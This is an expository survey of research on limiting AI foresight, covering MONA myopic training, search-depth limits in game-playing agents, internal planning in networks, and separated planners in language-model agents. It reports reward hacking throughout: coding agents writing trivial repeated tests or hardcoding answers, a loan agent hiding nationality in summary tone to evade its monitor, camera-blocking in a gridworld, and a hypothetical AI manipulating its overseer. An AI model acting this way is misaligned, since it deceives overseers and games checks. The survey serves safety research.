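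The flaw is that a test can be correct and still check almost nothing. Over ten runs per method, MONA reached a lower measured reward than ordinary training but produced programs that did better on thorough held-out tests, so the tax was positive only on measured reward. After about 500 training steps, one ordinarily trained agent was given the problem of sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

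Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why a myopic agent would avoid trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that the rater probably also scored thorough tests higher, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team never tried a rater that judged correctness alone, so the good result may depend on a preference missing from the rater's instructions. Lindner considers this realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten copies of one test strange.

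Some agents hacked the tests in a single step by writing a program that lists the expected answer to each one. MONA can't prevent this, so the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

#### Deciding on loans

The loan experiment used the same language model, with five runs per method. The agent first summarized an invented loan application, and a monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then saw only its own summary and had to accept or reject the loan. It gained 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 if it didn't.

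The researchers labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that uses it can average 1.

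Ordinary training raised the agent's score well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score. MONA reduced measured reward by up to 0.6 points but sacrificed roughly nothing in fair decisions, because 0.4 is the best score a fair agent can get.

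This experiment tests the myopic half of MONA much better than the approval half. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Writing the summaries also took little foresight. Lindner told Filan that each application held only about five to ten relevant facts, and that the agent could repeat them all because its summary had no length limit. If the application were long and the summary had to be short, the agent would have to choose which facts it would need later, and Lindner would expect MONA to lose some performance.

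#### Blocking a camera

Camera Dropbox is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera that watches the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first for a second reward.

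The researchers used the value function of a policy that does the job properly as the approval signal, and added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the agent's behaviour exactly for every horizon from 1 to 50 steps.

With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushes in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grows, the agent begins to block the camera, first from starting positions where this takes few steps and eventually from nearly all of them. With noisy approval, an agent with a very short horizon often fails at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon compensates for the overseer's mistakes. Lindner gave a rough range of five to fifteen steps for getting competent, honest behaviour with a noisy overseer. More noise narrows this range by raising its lower end, because the agent needs more steps to outperform a worse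 overseer, but it hardly changes the horizon at which blocking the camera becomes worthwhile.

The researchers also changed the setup so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. Longer horizons then stayed safe. A developer of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess how long a horizon is safe.

The results also hold for a neural network trained with PPO, the standard algorithm from the previous section. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the figures from the data that Google DeepMind released:

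| Training | Blocks the camera and hacks | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many training steps as it takes to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA also makes an agent less likely to discover a hack in the first place, but that doesn't explain this result, because the agent already knew the hack.

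### When a longer horizon earns less

A longer horizon doesn't reliably bring more capability and more risk, although the camera results suggest that it does. The choice between the left and right routes in the previous section was one exception. The appendix of *MONA* has a more extreme one, a single choice between an upper path and a lower path. Lindner, recalling the example for Filan, gave the rewards as +1, −10 and +100 on the upper path and −1, +10 and −100 on the lower.

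| Steps the agent counts | Upper path looks worth | Lower path looks worth | Choice | Reward actually earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The agent that counts only one step of reward does well by luck, because the first reward happens to favor the right choice. A similar coincidence can work against safety, since an agent may take the first step of a hack longer than its window if that step also earns a high reward within the window. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for long hacks, but it kept them from proving that a short horizon rules out hacks. Filan suggested that such cases would be rare in tasks where the reward at each step resembles the reward at the step before. Lindner liked the idea, but neither of them developed it.

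### What MONA would cost elsewhere

An agent that maximizes total reward will almost by definition collect more of it than a MONA agent. Whether the developer loses anything useful depends on how well the reward matches the goal. All three environments reward the wrong thing, so they were unlikely to show MONA doing much worse at what the designers wanted. They are useful for studying hacks, but Lindner conceded that nobody would build a real coding agent this way, and said he most wanted follow-up work to test MONA in more realistic settings.

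In Go, by contrast, winning is exactly what the designers want, so any reward an agent gives up is lost capability. *MONA* says that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with this method, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example overstates the problem. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and commentators partly understood it. Some of Go programs' new opening moves would be a harder test, because people see their point only after playing out about ten more moves. To quantify the lost capability, Filan proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

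Lindner expects MONA agents to become clearly better than people at some valuable work, though not as good as ordinary training with a perfect reward could make them. He reasons that judging is easier than inventing. He can often recognize an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of, and an agent trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than he is. The argument is weaker for ideas that look unpromising until somebody has tried them.

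MONA also costs money, because someone or something has to judge each step. Lindner thinks this expense probably outweighs the savings on computing. But some agents learned faster because approval led them to good first steps early on.

The step size affects both drawbacks. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research agent, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

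Developers already accept this kind of limit when they train a chatbot on human feedback, because they typically optimize a single response at a time. Lindner regards this as effectively MONA. The loss of capability would come from extending the practice to agents that work for hours.

In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems. They thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking before it did serious damage, and they advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures of a safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it, as the loan experiment showed.

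### Where approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging actions without using their outcomes. In the corridor, a table of values that an agent had learned from its own experience would work perfectly as approval, but it would also reintroduce all the behaviour that ordinary training had found, including hacks.

The researchers demonstrated this with the loan task. They passed the summary to a frozen copy of the model instead of a rater, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as approval. Although the training window was still one step long, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen copy responded to it.

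*MONA* ranks the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Very safe, but the agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Still quite safe, and less restrictive |
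| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack without realizing it |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Prevents only hacks that the simulation can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

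The main experiments used the second method. It is also the one that the researchers expect to be right most often.

In practice, developers would probably train a model to give the approval, and Heath made a first attempt at this in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated how likely the agent was to behave as intended, another estimated how likely it was to hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate may reflect too little training rather than a limitation of the method. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because hacking is harder than the intended task and an agent that rarely manages the task is unlikely to have learned to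 hack.

### The case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the whole approach in the 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. One of his objections is that it makes actions harder to evaluate. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can give it no reward at first, wait for the reply, and let the learning algorithm credit the email for the result. A myopic overseer has to decide at once whether the email was a good idea. Working out such consequences is a large part of what people want the agent to do for them, and when a strategy is new, nobody may know how much a single action helps.

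Defenders of myopic training reply that somebody has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. They would rather people make that prediction than an agent whose idea of a good result they can't yet trust. They also suggest letting the agent finish and then judging each action using the full record. This gives the overseer the missing information but removes much of the protection, because if the early actions lead the overseer to misjudge the final result, the overseer will approve of those actions too.

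The defenders' main argument concerns what happens when people make small mistakes. If an agent gets a reward for every berry it collects, seizing the world's farmland may be the best way to get more reward, but an overseer who sees the agent start to do that will disapprove. Ngo answers that approval must reflect the consequences of actions to train a capable agent. An overseer who approves of whatever should produce more berries creates much the same incentive as the reward did.

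Ngo also thinks that a long-term plan can fool an overseer before the agent carries it out. In Ngo's example, as Filan describes it, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The overseer likes the imagined book, perhaps because it will sell well, and approves without recognizing it as propaganda for AI. The agent is then rewarded for the first step of a manipulation that takes a whole book.

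Lindner accepted that such a plan could score highest under MONA, but doubted that training would find it. Training changes an agent gradually, so each early step towards the manipulation would have to get more approval than an honest alternative, and such steps usually look strange. Filan replied with a hypothetical AI whose early steps don't look strange. It makes a chemical that leaves people slightly intoxicated. The overseer imagines feeling good after taking it, approves for that reason, and so pushes the AI towards stronger versions. Lindner's only objection was that the overseer was letting the outcome influence the approval.

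Lindner and Filan agreed that the worst overseer is one who can predict that an action will succeed but not how. An overseer who can predict neither won't reward the action for the hack it enables, and one who can predict both will reject it. Lindner expects the dangerous case to be rare. But Filan pointed out that it can arise whenever an agent sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target, because the overseer can check the target but can't tell how the company or program will reach it. Agents that delegate much of their work would often create this situation.

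Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether the overseer is more capable than the agent. A stronger overseer, such as a team of people with AI assistants, can recognize a good action without seeing its result. If the agent is stronger, the overseer probably has to consider outcomes to give approval that improves the agent, and the protection weakens when people need it most. Both sides accept that myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks only in the short term.

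### The cost of myopic training in language models

Another experiment measured how much short-sighted training reduces a language model's ability to predict text. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network computes internal numbers that it can use again at later tokens. Ordinary training therefore adjusts the computation at each token both to predict the next token and to leave useful information for later ones. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this double role mathematically.

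Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed the second purpose. In their version of myopic training, the network can still read its earlier computations, but an error at a later token no longer changes how the network handles earlier ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.

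| Training | Loss | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. It did slightly better than the ordinary model near the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small model mostly leaves "breadcrumbs", meaning that what it computes to predict the next token also happens to help later.

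Myopic training hurts performance far more when a task requires preparation. Wu and colleagues invented a number problem in which the answer is sometimes the sum of separate calculations on each of the ten previous inputs. A small network can solve it by doing each calculation in advance, as the input arrives. When 30% of the answers took this form, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. When every answer took this form, the myopic model did no better than always answering zero.

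A later paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), helps explain the difference. It used the same myopic training on a task where the network must first notice which tokens came straight after the letter A, then find the most common of them. Two-layer networks could not learn this, because noticing an A had no immediate use at any token.

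But a network applies the same weights at every token. If information has an immediate use at some tokens, the network learns to compute it at every token, including those where it only helps later. Ordinary text probably offers many such uses, which would explain GPT-2's small loss. Sharing weights also means that myopic training doesn't remove all the preparation from a network. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that, without the myopic restriction, models trained only to predict the next token can carry information about several later tokens when the task requires it.

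Larger models also seem to lose more from myopic training. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and from 70 million parameters upwards the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. They started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from disrupting preparation that the larger models had already learned. A model trained myopically from the start might lose less. But passages of 64 tokens leave little room for the preparation that a long proof or program needs, so the loss on that kind of work could be much greater.

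## Limiting explicit search, and the planning that remains inside the network

Myopic training changes what an agent learns. A developer can instead leave training unchanged and limit the search that the finished agent runs before each action. Board games provide good evidence of how much this reduces capability.

### What the search uses, and what a depth limit removes

Monte Carlo tree search combines a world model, a policy and a value function. In Go or chess, the rules are an exact world model. The policy gives each move a starting probability, so the search concentrates on plausible moves. The value function lets the search stop before the end of the game.

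Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program from DeepMind in which one neural network supplies both the policy and the value function. The search runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

For each move, Q is the average value the search has found after it, P is the policy's starting probability for it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the average for every move on the path.

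Suppose the policy gives move X a probability of 0.7 and move Y 0.1, U equals P / (1 + N), and both averages start at zero. The first simulation tries X. If six simulations through X average −0.1, X's score falls to −0.1 + 0.7/7 = 0, so the next simulation tries Y, which still scores 0.1. When the simulations run out, the program favours the move it tried most often.

A developer can cap the depth of the search tree or the number of simulations. Each simulation adds one position to the tree, so a low cap on simulations also keeps the tree shallow. Neither cap changes the network. AlphaGo Zero's value function is trained to predict who will win, so even a search one move deep uses a prediction of a result that may be 200 moves away.

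In some programs the tree is also hard to read. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a world model that represents each future situation as a set of numbers and is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained a version that also had to reconstruct what the agent would see. Its world model was slightly more accurate and it behaved much the same, so making the branches viewable may reduce performance very little.

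### What search was worth in Go

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with its own network playing without search, where the move with the highest probability was always chosen. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
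| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

A gap of 200 Elo points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. The gap between AlphaGo Zero and its network without search is 2,130 points, so by the standard Elo formula the network would win about one game in 200,000. Without search, AlphaGo Zero would have been weaker than its developer's own program from two years earlier.

The network alone is still a strong player, and it owes that strength to search. During training, the program searched before every move (1,600 simulations in the first, three-day run) and then adjusted the network to reduce

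(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the network's prediction v of the winner z. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π, the shares of the search effort that went to each move. The third keeps the weights θ small. After each update, the network can immediately propose some moves that previously took a long search to find, and the next search starts from that better proposal. Researchers call this distilling the search into the network. A limit on search that applies only after training therefore doesn't remove any foresight the network has already learned.

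### Buying back search with training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, using a search tree of 64 positions. On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the size of the tree during play from 1 to 512 positions.

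With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search. This held down to a tree of one position, at which point the network plays alone. At that rate, a developer would need about 34 times as much training compute to replace a 64-position search entirely, and about 200 times as much to replace a 512-position search.

That is a large extra cost, but the developer pays it only once, whereas search costs money at every move. Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than extra training, and suggests it has an advantage because it has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare for all of them. For a system with many millions of users, extra training could still cost less overall. The developer of such a system might readily accept a limit on search, and the agent would be just as capable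 as before.

Later work suggests that AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than it needed to be. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago. If they carry over to Go, a network up to a hundred times larger would have played better with the same training compute. They may not, because Go has a much larger board and more possible moves. A larger network also takes longer to process each position. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such trends let a developer work out the best network size for a computing budget in advance.

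Neural networks can now play chess very well without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Without search, this policy network has a Lichess rating above 2,600.

### Planning helped most during training

Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search more carefully than the Go comparison did. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three Atari-style games and three simulated control problems. Some versions used search to choose actions during training, some to compute what the network should learn, and some for both. On the scale below, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full program.

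| Where the agent searched more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both uses during training, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and in the final test | 100% |

Removing search only from the finished agent lowered the median score by about ten points, while removing it during training as well lowered it by more than fifty. Limiting search after training does little harm on most of these tasks because the agent has already learned from deeper searches. The exceptions were Go and a control problem called Acrobot, which both benefited strongly from search in the final test.

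Hamrick and colleagues also varied the depth of the search during training from one step to unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. Depth made little difference on most tasks. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go, and unlimited depth made the agent worse at Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man. In these comparisons the trained network acted without search, so the results show how deep a search has to be during training to teach a good policy. They don't show how well a trained agent would perform if it could search only two steps ahead.

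More search in the final test did not reliably help either. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the standard setting, possibly because errors in the learned world model accumulate. Replacing that model with the real simulator added only about two points. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require little sophisticated reasoning, and Laidlaw and colleagues' later measurements of how much lookahead such games need support this. Limiting search may therefore reduce performance much more in a research project than in these games.

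### How a short search serves a long plan

The corridor shows why two steps can be enough. Suppose every value starts at zero, and in each round the agent updates every cell by looking one step ahead in an accurate world model. In the first round, D with the key gets a value of 1.00, because the exit is next to it. In the second round, C with the key gets 0.90. The values spread backwards one step per round, and in the sixth round C without the key reaches 0.59. An agent that searches two steps ahead would need only three rounds, but both agents would end up with the same table and six-step plan.

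A more recent experiment tested this with a planner that has a safety role. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated vehicles that must reach a goal without a collision. Before each action, a program called a shield checks whether the vehicle could still get to safety afterwards, for instance by braking. If it couldn't, older shields brake at once. The new one runs a search n steps deep and chooses the sequence with the highest

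(discounted rewards over n steps) + γⁿ × (learned value at the end)

The search is allowed to pass only through situations from which braking would still work. In one illustration, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the search, but the right one leads to a puddle beyond the last step searched. The planner goes left because the learned value reflects the puddle.

Banerjee and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps on their hardest task, in which the vehicle has to pass through moving gaps in two thick rotating walls. Episodes could last 500 steps. The one-step planner earned much less reward than the other two and triggered the shield far more often. The nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one, but both eventually performed equally well. The researchers' theory predicts this kind of pattern, because with enough computation the loss shrinks roughly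 in proportion to γⁿ as the horizon n grows, much like the ceiling on reward beyond the horizon described earlier.

The experiment also shows an advantage of explicit search, which is that a developer can forbid the planner from entering certain situations and still get useful behaviour. On the same task, the five-step planner earned an average of 13.0 points, compared with −0.9 for a shield that only brakes. But the planner had a perfect, deterministic world model and acted only when the shield stepped in. An agent that plans every action with a learned model might need a longer horizon.

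A short search works only if the value function suits it. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless of the policy, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a search just large enough to try each action once did substantially worse than no search. This happened even with a perfect simulator, so errors in the world model were not the cause.

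Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the policy and the value function. The agent seldom sees what follows from moves it rarely makes, so it estimates their value poorly, and a search that compares every move will often pick the one with the largest overestimate. In the corridor, an agent that always fetches the key first might wrongly value D without the key at 0.70 instead of 0.53. A one-step search would then prefer D to B, which is worth 0.66, and the agent would arrive at a locked door without the key. The usual tree search avoids most such errors because the policy steers it away from unfamiliar moves. A developer who switches to a simpler or more restricted search after training can therefore lose more capability than the change in depth suggests.

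### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela's policy network receives one chess position and outputs a probability for every legal move, without any search. It could in principle play well by recognizing patterns alone. Jenner and colleagues found that in difficult positions it also represents moves it has not yet made.

The network is a transformer, like most language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers could therefore look for information about a future move on the square where the piece would land. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

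To find which squares mattered, the researchers changed a detail of the position, such as adding a piece, and copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered position into its calculation for the original. Doing this for the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) could cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square had less than a third of the effect, measured in log odds.

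They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The connection's strength is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the probability of the correct move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe, a simple model that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they used an untrained copy of Leela.

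These results cover one line of play in unusually tactical positions. Cruz (2025) extended them in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network processes alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far ahead this extends depends heavily on the position. Leela's training helps explain this, because the network learned to imitate the results of tree searches run by an earlier version.

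Internal look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 hard puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at some middle layer but not in its final output. The same tests as before showed that look-ahead was working normally. The later layers favoured quiet, solid moves over sacrifices, and when the researchers weakened that tendency, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

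A plan can be present and active in a network without being the one the network follows, which complicates supervising the network by reading its plans. Behavioural tests can also underestimate the network's foresight. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value function rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose, and the full engine found the correct moves when given enough search.

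### A Sokoban agent that plans without searching

Unlike Leela, which learned from the results of search, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) learns only from reward. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2019 as a model-free agent, meaning it has no separate world model. Its best-known task is Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

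The DRC keeps a memory laid out like the board. In the standard version, each of the three layers stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. When a layer updates a square, it reads mainly that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, so information can spread across the board a few squares at a time. The memory carries over between moves, which lets unfinished calculations continue.

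Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that DRC agents do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which uses search. To test whether their agent was planning, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

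They then tested whether the agent used these routes. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long path for the agent, and altered its memory to mark the short path as one it would never take. The agent took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. A similar change to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of the same size worked in at most 34%.

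In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict the agent's pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Letting the agent think for six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, mostly on puzzles with long solutions. The agent had also learned to give itself more time to compute by sometimes walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times. A cap on an agent's computation per action could therefore fail if the agent can delay the action.

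These researchers disagreed at first about whether the agent compares different plans. Bush and colleagues thought its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compares several complete plans, though they had low confidence in that conclusion.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues largely settled the question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) by working out how the network builds a plan. Many channels each stand for a direction, so a high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Routes start at boxes and targets and grow square by square. Negative numbers at an obstacle spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

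When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Strengthening the weights that extend routes also enabled the agent to solve a 40×40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

The researchers describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a network that has learned to pursue a goal by optimizing internally. Christiano raised this possibility about training in general. The agent's internal scoring also differs from the reward it was trained on. Training penalized every step, but the scores the agent gives routes ignore length, and it usually chooses short routes only because they connect first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody could have found it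 by reading the reward function.

### What a limit on depth leaves out

Under a rule limiting search depth, the DRC would count as completely restricted because it runs no explicit search, yet it plans dozens of steps ahead. To shorten an agent's foresight, developers would have to limit other things too. They could restrict search during training, which reduced MuZero's score on the median task by more than half, but even that version kept a value function that took account of distant rewards. They could shorten the optimization horizon, though the MONA and language-model experiments suggest that this would also reduce performance.

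If developers limit only the search, competition gives them a reason to recover the lost capability by training a larger network for longer, which worked for Jones's agents. The planning inside that network would then be harder to inspect than a readable search tree. The DRC has only 1.3 million weights and a memory that matches the board square by square, but the researchers who analyzed it still couldn't label 21 of its 96 channels. Leela is about 80 times larger, and Jenner and colleagues did not work out exactly how its look-ahead operates.

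It is unclear how often limiting search would have this effect, because none of these experiments trained matched agents under strict and loose search limits and then compared their internal planning. Bush and colleagues found signs of internal planning in a second type of network and in a second game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Something similar may happen in language models. Sandmann and colleagues compare a model's written reasoning to a search, in which the model proposes lines of thought and reinforcement learning trains the successful ones back into its weights. If a developer then shortened the written reasoning, the model would keep some of what it had learned from the longer reasoning. Frontier models can answer more and more without written reasoning, which fits this account but could have other causes. Sandmann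 and colleagues also cite work from 2024 and 2026 in which language models had the correct answer at a middle layer and then replaced it, in some cases with one that agreed with the user. As in chess, neither the output nor the internal calculation alone would show how far ahead such a model can plan.

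## Separate planners in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually write their plans in words, so a developer can move the planning into a separate model without building a search tree or a world model. The planning model and the model that carries out the plan exchange text. How much capability the agent loses depends mainly on how much information the planner receives during the task.

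### One trip, three designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon for at most €900. The dates are in an email from the organizers.

In the simplest design, one model plans and acts in a single context, the running text it reads before each action. It opens the email, searches for flights and reads the results. The cheapest flight lands at one in the morning, so the model looks for a hotel with a night desk. It can use everything that has happened so far, but the context also fills up with flight lists and error messages that it has to reread each time. ReAct, a common version of this design, prompts the model to reason before each action.

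The second design has a planner and an executor. The planner writes a list of steps: find the dates, book a flight, book a hotel, send the itinerary. The executor, usually another language model with access to the tools, carries out each step and reports back. The planner reads these short reports instead of raw search results, which keeps irrelevant detail out of its context. But if the executor books a flight that arrives late and reports only the booking and its €310 price, the planner may choose a hotel that locks its doors at midnight. Some versions let the planner revise the list after every report, and others only when a step fails.

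The third design fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL's planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. From these it writes a program, which for the trip might look like this:

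```
dates  = extract(read_email("conference"), "dates")
flight = cheapest(search_flights("Lisbon", dates))
hotel  = cheapest(search_hotels("Lisbon", dates))
if flight.price + hotel.price <= 900:
    book(flight)
    book(hotel)
else:
    ask_user("Over budget. Book anyway?")
```

A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the dates. Ordinary software then runs the program. The planning model never receives the email, the flights or the prices. Outside data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. This program has a branch for a trip that is too expensive but none for a late arrival, so it books the cheapest hotel even if the front desk will be closed when the traveler arrives.

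### Splitting the work between planner and executor

Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, compared a single model with designs that split its work. All used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on tool-using tasks from the MCPBench benchmark, with 15 tasks per configuration. In the fully separated design, a planner, an executor and a memory each ran on their own server. Sompalle also varied the number of distractors, irrelevant extras the agent had to ignore, from 6 to 25.

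Every design completed every task, so on that measure separation cost nothing. The quality of the work was lower, though:

| Quality score (0–10) | Single model | Fully separated |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter accuracy | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Tool appropriateness | 7.80 | 6.94 |
| Grounding | 7.49 | 7.37 |
| Dependency awareness | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| Planning effectiveness | 4.77 | 4.63 |

The two large losses are in choosing tools and giving them the right details. Planning hardly changed, and with so few tasks, the three smaller gaps could be due to chance. Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o uses the record of its earlier tool calls as a kind of informal reasoning, and that a separated model can no longer see this record.

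Separation did make the agent's speed more stable. As the distractors rose from 6 to 25, the single model slowed from 71 to 231 seconds, a factor of 3.24, while the separated design slowed from 189 to 260 seconds, a factor of 1.38. These factors overstate the separated design's advantage because it started much slower. Even with 25 distractors, it took 29 seconds longer than the single model. If each design kept slowing at its own average rate, the separated design would become the faster one at about 31 distractors, more than Sompalle tested. A halfway design, in which the planner and executor shared one memory, was best on none of the five quality scores and slowed by a factor of 2.26.

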